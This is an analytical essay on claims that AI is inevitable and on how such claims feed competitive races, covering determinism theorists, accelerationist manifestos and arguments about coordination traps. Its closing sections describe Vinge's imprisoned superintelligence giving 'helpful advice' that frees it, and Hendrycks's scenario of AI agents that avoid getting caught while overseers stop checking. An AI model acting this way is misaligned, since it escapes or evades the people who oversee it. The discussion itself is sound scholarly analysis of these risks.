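# Claims that AI is inevitable, and how they feed competitive races

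## What it means to say a technology cannot be stopped

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The idea goes back at least to Karl Marx, who wrote in the nineteenth century that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. It is now common in talk about artificial intelligence (AI), which company heads, investors, politicians and critics describe as coming whatever anyone decides, some with relief and others with dread.

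People act on the belief that AI cannot be stopped. A company that expects its rivals to build a powerful system has a reason to build one first, and a government that expects another state to do so has a reason to hurry. When each side speeds up or takes less care because it expects the other to get ahead, they are in a race. The belief may have caused the race, or people may hold it because they see a race already under way, and the two cases look much alike to those involved.

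*AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2025) examines more than 1,200 pieces of digital content and argues that the idea of AI on a predetermined path is a social construction that does serious harm to the environment and marginalized communities. A study of language can trace how this idea spreads, but whether the idea is accurate is a separate question, and the answer depends on what exactly is supposed to be inevitable.

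### Five claims in one word

A person who calls AI inevitable may mean that it will arrive, that it will arrive at a certain time or in a certain form, that it will have certain effects on society, or that restraint by any one actor would be futile. These claims need different evidence, and people often accept one while rejecting others.

The claim about arrival is that somebody will build advanced AI eventually. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), took this view of industrial technology. He argued that it advances through stages in a fixed order, so no society reaches hydroelectric power without first mastering steam, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. But he denied that anyone could predict when discoveries would come, and he thought governments and markets influence where a society applies its technology. He was sure the computer would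 bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not predict whether capitalists or commissars would rule over them.

A claim about timing adds a date by which artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, will exist. Anyone who holds this without conditions is also committed to saying that AGI will arrive, but to nothing further. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was achievable "in the immediate future" and urged him to keep in contact with physicists and support faster experiments. That advice makes sense only if the date was near and it was still undecided who would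 get there first.

Claims of inevitability can also concern the form a technology takes. Today's leading AI systems are very large general-purpose models, which a few companies train with enormous amounts of data and computing power. An engineer might think this is the only design that can work and still believe that governments could prevent anyone from building it. The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt claims about form even where a technology's arrival looks certain. In *Networks of Power*, the historian Thomas Hughes studied electrification between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts that Chicago and Berlin came to rely on a few large central power stations, while London had a great many small ones across the city. The basic technology was the same, and Hughes traced the differences to factors such as municipal boundaries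 and the economic interests of large customers. He held that London's arrangement slowed its industrial growth.

If a technology's social effects are fixed, they must follow once the technology exists. The technology researcher danah boyd, in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), describes determinism as reasoning of the form "if x, then y". Someone who is certain that social media will destroy democracy has not claimed that people must build it, and has given them a reason not to. Theodore Kaczynski, the American who carried out a bombing campaign against modern technology, held roughly this combination of views. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, considers him perhaps the purest representative of determinism, since he thought people were wholly enslaved to technology. But Kaczynski thought the only free act left to people was to reject technology outright.

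The last of the five claims, that restraint by any one actor is futile, bears most directly on races. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), found this claim in the writings of scientists who had regrets. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum physics, reasoned that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wrote in 1947 that suppressing his work would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

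Both men were reasoning about individuals acting alone. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists, worried about the dangers of their experiments on DNA, together halted part of the work. Winner knew of no earlier moratorium like it. The moratorium did not last, because the scientists decided that existing safeguards were adequate, and people at their meetings kept objecting that less scrupulous researchers could soon do the same experiments. Still, a biologist could consistently think it pointless to withdraw alone but worthwhile to withdraw with everyone else. Game theorists call this kind of situation an assurance game. In such a situation, "If we don't do it, somebody else will" is as much a reason to seek an agreement that binds the others as it is to go ahead.

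People easily move from one of these claims to another, and then to advice. In *The inevitability fetish*, a blog post on AI, jodi7768 complains that people conflate "you can't stop it" with "you should not stop it" and with the demand to build it as fast as possible. The post compares AI to death, which nobody can prevent but hardly anybody wants to hasten for that reason. Even a sound argument that AI will arrive does not settle whether people should hurry to build it.

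### Technological determinism and its theorists

The French thinker Jacques Ellul held one of the bleakest versions of determinism. He wrote about *la technique*, which covers much more than machinery. Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, quotes the definition of technique as all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that have "absolute efficiency". Ellul thought that technique had become autonomous and concluded, in a sentence Winner quotes, that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

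The process Ellul had in mind is fairly ordinary, though it can sound mystical. Winner reads him as describing thousands of researchers who each work on the next problem in front of them, inside institutions that reward finding solutions but not suppressing them, so nobody has to intend the combined result. Ellul also denied being a fatalist. He wrote that people are determined but can overcome necessity, and that freedom consists in doing so.

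Heilbroner's case was more empirical. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. Technology also rarely advances in leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. He also thought technology's general direction could be predicted some decades ahead. Two constraints, in his view, explain the order in which technologies appear: the stock of knowledge and what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, which requires an existing metalworking industry.

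Heilbroner admitted that this reasoning risks a familiar fallacy, since whatever sequence did occur will look necessary afterwards. He also gave a good counterexample to any stronger thesis. France and England both had the system of interchangeable parts early on, but it failed to take hold in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that technology exerts a "soft determinism" specific to a period of history. Under capitalism, technical change had been unleashed while the public bodies that might guide it were "still rudimentary", so people experienced it as an outside force. On this account, determinism holds partly because those bodies are weak, and it would become less true if they grew stronger.

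According to Winner, anyone who holds the strong doctrine must believe that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both. The usual objection is that nobody can isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets, politics and the rest, particularly when those things also shape the technology. Winner accepted the difficulty but thought critics used it to avoid a real phenomenon. One of his examples is J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer recalled that people could argue against having the weapon at all in 1949, when the design was poor, but that by 1951 the design was "technically so sweet" that the argument stopped.

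In 1951 the decision was still in human hands, but the people concerned had stopped treating it as a decision. The political scientist Bruce Bimber calls this normative determinism, a term Buzzoni adopts, in which efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical debate about what to build. Bimber distinguishes it from nomological determinism, the view that technology follows laws that human effort cannot much alter. The distinction is useful for AI because people often see that nobody is choosing and conclude that choice is impossible.

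Hughes offered an alternative, technological momentum, that keeps something of the determinists' intuition. Early in the life of a large system, people have many options. There was good reason to think that direct current, which Thomas Edison backed, could have served in place of the alternating current that the industry adopted. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, describes how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. Later, engineers have trained in one way of working, factories make parts for it, and banks have invested in it, so changing course becomes very expensive. People build this momentum by training, investing and organizing, so a claim of inevitability that is false when an industry is young may be nearly true twenty years later, partly because people believed it.

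Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, also distinguishes two uses of determinism in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). People use it to describe how technology and society develop, and to justify decisions. Buzzoni quotes her observation that it survives in the replies of politicians and policy makers when somebody questions whether a new technology is needed or appropriate. Company managers use it the same way. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) studies the stories that leaders tell to justify publicly where their organizations are going, and treats such stories as always political. An executive who says that AI will replace a department may be making a forecast, or may be presenting a choice as inevitable. A self-serving forecast can be right, but the motive is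 a reason to ask for evidence.

### Optimism, pessimism and choice

People who fear AI do not necessarily believe that anyone can control it. Determinism is the view that nobody can choose the outcome of a technology, and both optimists and pessimists can hold or reject it, which gives four positions. Feenberg notes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that after the Second World War, some determinists praised technology for modernizing society, while others blamed it for a crisis of culture.

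| | The outcome will be good | The outcome will be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can choose it** | Progress will deliver, and people should adapt | Harm is coming, and people can only brace for it |
| **People can choose it** | Good results depend on good decisions | Harm is likely unless people act to prevent it |

Winner's *Prophets of Inevitability*, published in MIT Technology Review in 1998, gave examples of writers who treated technological change as inevitable. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had announced twelve "laws" of the digital era. A gloomier writer in *Forbes* feared that tracking technology might make everyone a slave of the state, but concluded: "Let the chips fall where they may." Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, left more room for choice. He hoped for more harmony among people, on the condition that they worked for what they thought good. The American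 senator Bernie Sanders also thinks people have a choice, but he is more pessimistic. In a video of October 2025, he warned that AI might destroy perhaps 100 million jobs within ten years and that its effect would probably be "profoundly dehumanizing". He then proposed a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and national health insurance.

Zachary nonetheless counts Sanders among the determinists, because Sanders treats AI as a force acting on society from outside. They mostly stop disagreeing once the claims are separated, because Sanders takes the arrival of AI for granted but thinks its social effects are open. A person can be in the top row of the table for one claim and the bottom row for another. People can also believe in choice to different degrees, and boyd recommends thinking of a technology as making some futures easier to reach and others harder,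 rather than in terms of "if x, then y". This lets someone say that an outcome is very likely without calling it fixed.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The standard account of how a belief about the future can help to bring it about comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing and solvent, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Each depositor now has good reason to withdraw before the others do, and that reason gets stronger as the queue grows. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals leave the bank unable to pay, as the rumour claimed.

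Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes behaviour which makes it come true. The term also needs to cover beliefs that are not yet true or false, as beliefs about rivals often are, since a rival may not have decided what to do. The mechanism works only where people can respond to a prediction; as Merton remarked, forecasts of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. He also gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Afterwards the prophets cite events as proof that they were right, which Merton called a "reign of error". He called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", in which people respond to a prediction in ways that make it fail. A warning about a dangerous race could therefore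 help to cause the race or help to prevent it.

Winner applied Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy to technology in 1998: "If everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will become so." This is too strong as a general law, because some trends would continue whatever people thought. Telling the cases apart requires asking whether the outcome would have happened if people had not believed in it. The bank in Merton's example would have survived for years without the rumour, so the belief caused its failure. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would only have led depositors to find out sooner.

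Merton could stipulate that the bank in his example was sound, but real cases need comparisons. He gave one from American labour history. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few other jobs, so the charge came to look accurate. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, their strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which showed that exclusion had led to it. With AI there is only one world to observe, so the evidence has to be less direct: what people said when they made a decision, whether they had sufficient other motives such as profit, and what they did when their view of a rival changed.

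The test also needs a precisely stated outcome, as the 1939 letter illustrates. Fear of a German bomb led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first. According to Zachary, Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The prophecy of a German bomb was therefore not self-fulfilling, but belief in it helped to produce an American bomb. If Heisenberg was right that discoverers are replaceable, someone would have discovered the underlying physics anyway. A wartime crash programme is much harder to imagine without the fear of a German bomb. Belief can change when a technology arrives, who builds it and how carefully, even where it does not change whether the technology arrives.

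## Optimists who see progress as a force to be trusted

Many people who say that nobody can stop technological progress give no reason. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) gave one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and later optimists about AI have borrowed from him freely.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil starts from the fact that people use each generation of tools to make the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design faster ones. Growth that builds on itself in this way is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every period. As computers become better value, people also spend more on developing them, which raises the growth rate. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then find another. Kurzweil concludes that progress will keep accelerating until the "Singularity", a period of change so rapid that it breaks the continuity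 of human history.

His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend ran through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so he did not worry about the approaching end of any one of them.

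Kurzweil accompanies the plot with a simple model. In it, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then lets N, total spending on computing, grow exponentially too. This gives dW/dt = kNW, so the growth rate, kN, also increases over time.

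These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. If useful ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, the same feedback produces slower growth. Kurzweil also simply assumes that N grows exponentially, but N is money that people decide to spend, partly because of what they expect. He comes close to admitting this in a joke. His essay opens by promising "you" $40 trillion, by which he means everybody together. If all investors accepted the exponential view, he argues, the total value of shares should triple from about $20 trillion, a gain of $40 trillion. Belief in the law would then make it easier for technology companies to raise the money that the law depends on.

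His argument was weaker when he moved from computing speed per dollar, which can be measured, to progress in general, which has no clear unit. He thought the rate of progress doubled every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* calculates that this means 7% more progress each year than the year before, and finds that wildly implausible for human knowledge or well-being.

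Kurzweil thought competition drives technological progress. When he sold speech-recognition software, the previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the latest version's price, and he could not give away the one before that. He wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the progression. This makes his determinism conditional, rather like Heilbroner's, since progress is unstoppable only while firms compete. It also left room for rules. The computer scientist Bill Joy had urged people to give up some dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil called giving up technological advance "economic suicide", and feared that broad bans would leave the expertise to terrorists. But he supported regulatory oversight and narrow bans, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

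### Markets and thermodynamics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, adopted Kurzweil's law but dropped most of the caution. He argues that everything good depends on growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can supply growth for ever. He thinks free markets are the best way to find and spread useful technology, and he uses the philosopher Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of the two. He considers AI the most useful technology because it can help to solve every problem, including disease and car crashes. He therefore believes that slowing AI leads to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

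That last step includes the lives AI might save but omits any deaths it might cause. By the same reasoning, doctors would be wrong to spend time testing a new drug.

Andreessen treats progress as dependent on human choices, although he sounds like a determinist. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", with the purpose of ensuring that Kurzweil's law comes true. That effort would be unnecessary if it were a law of nature. He also blames excessive precaution for the country's failure to build the 1,000 nuclear power plants that President Nixon called for in 1973, with a target date of 2000. If he is right, people in a rich market economy rejected a valuable technology. His manifesto ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined". Andreessen trusts the market to choose well, and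 *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that this faith in markets is more concerning than the accelerationists' faith in technology.

Among the "patron saints" whom Andreessen lists at the end is a Twitter user called Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in a tweet of May 2022. The movement's most unusual argument appeals to physics. As *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

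1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Futures that contain more of this kind of matter are exponentially more probable.
3. Life, intelligence, companies and capitalism all grew out of this tendency. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which finds resources by letting many competitors try different things.
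4. Regulation reduces the variety of things that people try, and so slows adaptation.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process to go faster.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces the physics to the work of Jeremy England, who studies how matter adapts to flows of energy. The paper accepts that life may maximize entropy production on a planet, given certain constraints. But on the scale of the universe, black holes produce far more entropy than civilizations could, so treating entropy as a guide to what the universe favors would imply that we should build black holes.

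A more important gap in the argument, for a movement devoted to speed, is that thermodynamics describes which way a process tends to go, but not how fast. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, for example, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. So even if physics did favour larger and cleverer civilizations, that would be no reason to hurry towards them. Nor does a tendency in nature mean that people should act to further it. A reader commenting beneath the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

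The case against regulation rests on Fisher's theorem from biology, by which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. This is a reasonable argument for letting many firms experiment, because the failures disappear and the rest carry on, as when a badly run company goes bankrupt. But many critics of fast AI development fear accidents that would harm everyone and leave no successful competitors to learn from them.

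Andreessen and Jezos also differ over what they trust progress to deliver. Andreessen insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us". The *Notes* declare no particular allegiance to biological life, and predict that intelligence will move to other materials to spread to the stars. A reader could accept every factual claim in both documents and still think the future described in the *Notes* would be a disaster.

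### Altman's and Amodei's essays

The heads of AI companies tend to write more cautiously. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett (2026) examines two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of its competitor Anthropic. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions present social arrangements as natural. Barkett concludes that the essays share a structure despite their differences in style and length. Each writer distances himself from salesmanship and then makes enormous promises. Each describes AGI as the next stage of history, mentions risks without letting them change that account, and makes his company seem necessary without presenting it as a business.

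The reading of Altman relies on a passage that describes humanity moving from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then the Industrial Age, with the path to an Intelligence Age "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone decides to go there. Altman also sums up the research behind today's AI as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who bet money on it. Amodei objects to leaders who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but also predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. He writes that simple moral intuitions eventually lead to democracy and the rule of law, that humanity was "already headed" there, and that AI can get it there sooner.

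Some of this evidence can be read differently. Altman lists human will among the things that pave the path, which suggests that people have to build it. Barkett calls "deep learning worked" a passive construction, but the verb is active, and saying that a technology worked does not deny that people designed it. Amodei's sentence is about political values and begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", so it is weak evidence that he thinks AGI is bound to arrive.

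Barkett sensibly judges whether an admission of doubt is sincere by whether it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's opening remarks about propaganda and grandiosity probably fail this test. But he also lists five things that limit how far intelligence can speed up research, including the pace of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett grants that this list is a real attempt to set bounds, but then treats it as a way of making the predictions look calculated. If stating limits and omitting them both count as persuasion, it is hard to see what Amodei could have written that would be evidence against the theory.

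The larger claim, that a company's position pushes its leader towards this kind of writing, rests on two essays of the same genre. Barkett argues that competitors have reasons to sound different, so a shared structure needs explaining. But they also want the same investors, recruits and lenient regulators, and Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the likeness. Comparisons with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI remain to be done, as does any study of whether readers believed the essays. The evidence is stronger for Barkett's observation that neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, so readers learn that a technology is coming but very little about the companies deciding to build it.

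### The stream and the ship's captain

Mechanize, an American start-up, announces its purpose openly. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported on its launch in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work. Six months later Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, published the company's argument that it had little choice. People imagine humanity as a ship's captain who can pick a destination, they write, but it is more like a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can hold the water up for a while and cannot keep it from the valley floor. Their reasoning has five steps:

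1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and someone usually makes each one soon after it becomes possible. The order is therefore largely fixed.
2. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power. They cannot give up one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, such as nuclear weapons.
3. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.
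4. The full automation of work is therefore inevitable.
5. It will also bring abundance and medical cures, so people should speed it up.

The argument depends heavily on step 2, and Luke Drago complains in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could refute that step. If a society gives up a technology, a defender can always say that its advantage was not decisive. Barnett and colleagues come close to doing this with human cloning, which they set aside because its benefits would take many decades to appear. They may well be right about cloning, but testing the general rule would require saying in advance which technologies offer decisive advantages and then seeing what happened to them. Drago also disputes the evidence for convergence. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations arrived at separately, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never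 used them for transport.

Step 5, the claim about good results, gets much less support than the rest. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author is broadly sympathetic to technological determinism, points out that the claim gets a paragraph and a half and no evidence. The earlier steps don't provide any either, because they are about which technologies win in competition, and a technology can win without making people better off.

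### Why hurry the inevitable?

The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago takes this as a sign that the company does not believe its own thesis, since nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. The same objection applies to optimists who campaign against regulation, since they seem to have no reason to oppose laws if no law can stop progress.

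Their best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that the direction of progress is fixed but its pace is not. Barnett and colleagues make this point when they write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". The reply succeeds, because a person who is certain that somebody will eventually cure cancer still has an excellent reason to oppose a ten-year delay. Drago cites Karl Marx as another believer in inevitability who recruited helpers, but Marx had the same reply. He wrote in *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development, though it can shorten and lessen the birth pangs.

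Anyone who gives this reply, however, concedes that governments have a choice about when AI arrives, because barriers can delay it. People can use the extra years to test systems, pass laws or build defences, so choosing when AI arrives may also mean choosing what form it takes and what effects it has. The case for haste can then no longer rest on inevitability, and depends instead on whether AI will be better if it comes sooner. Optimists who think more people will die if AI is delayed disagree about this with pessimists who think more will die if it is rushed, but both accept that policy can change the date.

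The engineers who answer the advertisement are in a similar position. If their work speeds up automation, they share responsibility for its early arrival, and if it doesn't, they had little reason to join. Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". Any other laboratory that reasons the same way would count Mechanize among those "others".

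Nick Land, the source of Andreessen's phrase "techno-capital machine", suggests a different reason to promote technology as inevitable. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes his definition of "hyperstition" as "the experimental (techno)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". Land thought capitalism was especially sensitive to hyperstition because confidence strengthens an economy and doubt weakens it. On this view, people say a technology is coming because saying so helps bring it about. This would explain why optimists campaign for progress, but it conflicts with their claim that progress has a fixed direction, since the technology might not arrive if people lost confidence in it.

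### Choosing what to accelerate

Some optimists reject determinism. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm. But he did not expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead technology in the best directions, and he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software.

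Drago defends a broader version of the idea, differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that the remedy for a danger is ready in time. His main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidized it and investors backed it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price, as it now does. He sees similar choices in AI's history, since Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit living on donations. He wants companies to build AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. He argues that people who fear for their jobs will pay for such tools, but only while they still have wages, so companies have to start early.

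Barnett and colleagues can reply that renewable energy won because it became cheap, and that an assisted worker may never be as cheap as a machine working alone. Drago claims only that such tools can keep people competitive "for a long time", which still allows for them to lose in the end. A problem with Buterin's proposal is that defence and attack often use the same knowledge. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both the people repairing it and the people breaking in.

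Defensive acceleration has an advantage when rivals distrust one another, because a country can start without an agreement. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, but better vaccines and more secure networks make it safer whatever its rivals do. These defences will not, however, slow anyone else's work on more dangerous systems.

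## Pessimists who see AI as beyond human control

Pessimists about AI have two different fears about losing control. One is that an AI system will escape from the people who run it. The other is that people have already lost control of AI development, because competition pushes companies and governments to continue regardless of what they would prefer. Either could happen without the other. A single cautious world government might build an AI system and then be unable to switch it off. Or every AI system might obey its owner while the owners, each afraid of falling behind, together produced a world that none of them wanted.

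Fear that AI itself would be uncontrollable is a reason not to build it, but people who fear that no one can control its development may conclude that holding back is pointless, and those who do are likely to race.

### Machines that escape their makers

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Good (1965), set out the classic argument for why machines might escape human control. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough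 to tell us how to keep it under control". He made this argument as part of a case for haste, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine it. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Engineers could instead build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and that competition would then favour the dangerous ones.

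That last step moves from the machine to the process, about which Vinge made a sweeping claim: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He believed progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban merely ensures that "someone else will get them first". This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but if every government enforced the ban, it is unclear who that someone else would be, unless a secret group could do the work unaided. Vinge still thought people could influence the Singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

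### A process that nobody steers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more careful version of the idea that whatever can happen will. His "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". There are many routes to the same capability, and even if funders neglect a technology for decades, general advances in instruments and understanding will make it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. On this argument, decisions about research affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

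Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, would be an example of the second. The conjecture assumes that no such ban would last, so nobody can use it to prove that a ban is impossible. It also contains no dates, so a government could accept it and still try to delay superintelligence for a century. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it, and that the results may depend on laws, individual choices and the order in which technologies arrive.

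The conjecture does not explain why people would carry on with something they feared. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain this in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about a poem in which Allen Ginsberg blames the demon Moloch for the misery of modern civilization. Alexander remarks that nobody believes in the demon, but he finds it useful to picture the system as an agent because doing so shows how far the system is from being one, and so how little anybody controls it.

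His best example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. If *k* of the other farmers have disconnected their filters, a farmer who filters earns 700 − *k* dollars, and one who doesn't earns 999 − *k*. A farmer therefore gains $299 by disconnecting, whatever the others do, and costs the other 999 farmers a dollar each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the harmful choice is always best for each player, though they would all be better off if nobody made it than if everyone did.

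Each farmer can still choose to run a filter, but no single farmer can clean the lake. In Alexander's story, every farmer except Mike signs a pact to filter. Mike earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they gradually stop filtering too. But the pact has no penalty. If somebody could fine polluters $300 a month, Mike would earn a dollar more by running a filter. The story is therefore a strong argument against relying on goodwill, but it gives little reason to think enforcement would fail.

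Alexander also borrows Bostrom's idea of a "dictatorless dystopia". In his version, every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing anyone who disobeys or who fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate this, yet they all comply. Alexander treats the fish farms as a similar trap, but the farmers have a reason to pollute whatever they expect of one another, whereas the citizens comply only because they expect the others to enforce the rules. If the citizens all came to believe that enforcement had ended, it would end, but a similar change of belief would not stop the farmers from polluting. This difference matters for AI, and people who describe AI as a trap of this kind seldom specify which of the two they mean.

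Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that the result would change if they were 95% selfish. That is doubtful in the case of the lake. If being 95% selfish means counting other people's losses at a twentieth of one's own, a farmer would count the harm to others as about $50, well below the $299 gained by disconnecting the filter, and would still disconnect it. Farmers would keep their filters by choice only if they gave the losses of others almost a third of the weight of their own. A better reply is that competition is often less fierce than in the story. Many firms earn enough to bear some extra costs without going out of business, so they can keep a value that a rival has given up.

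### Selection and replacement

*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* points out that Alexander's summaries repeatedly describe one dynamic, in which one competitor gets ahead by sacrificing something they all value and the rest must do the same or lose. This resembles natural selection, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues will apply to AI systems themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI could meet all three because companies adapt AI systems to different jobs, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest.

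Hendrycks imagines firms that give their AI agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful firm tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser limit has more options, so it tends to do better, and other firms copy it. Meanwhile, overseers who have found nothing to correct for months stop checking. Companies and countries that resist will "simply be outcompeted". A developer can build a considerate AI but cannot make anyone else adopt it. Later, AI systems design their successors, many generations pass in minutes, and the original designers' intentions stop mattering, so people who could not control the competition lose control of the AI systems too.

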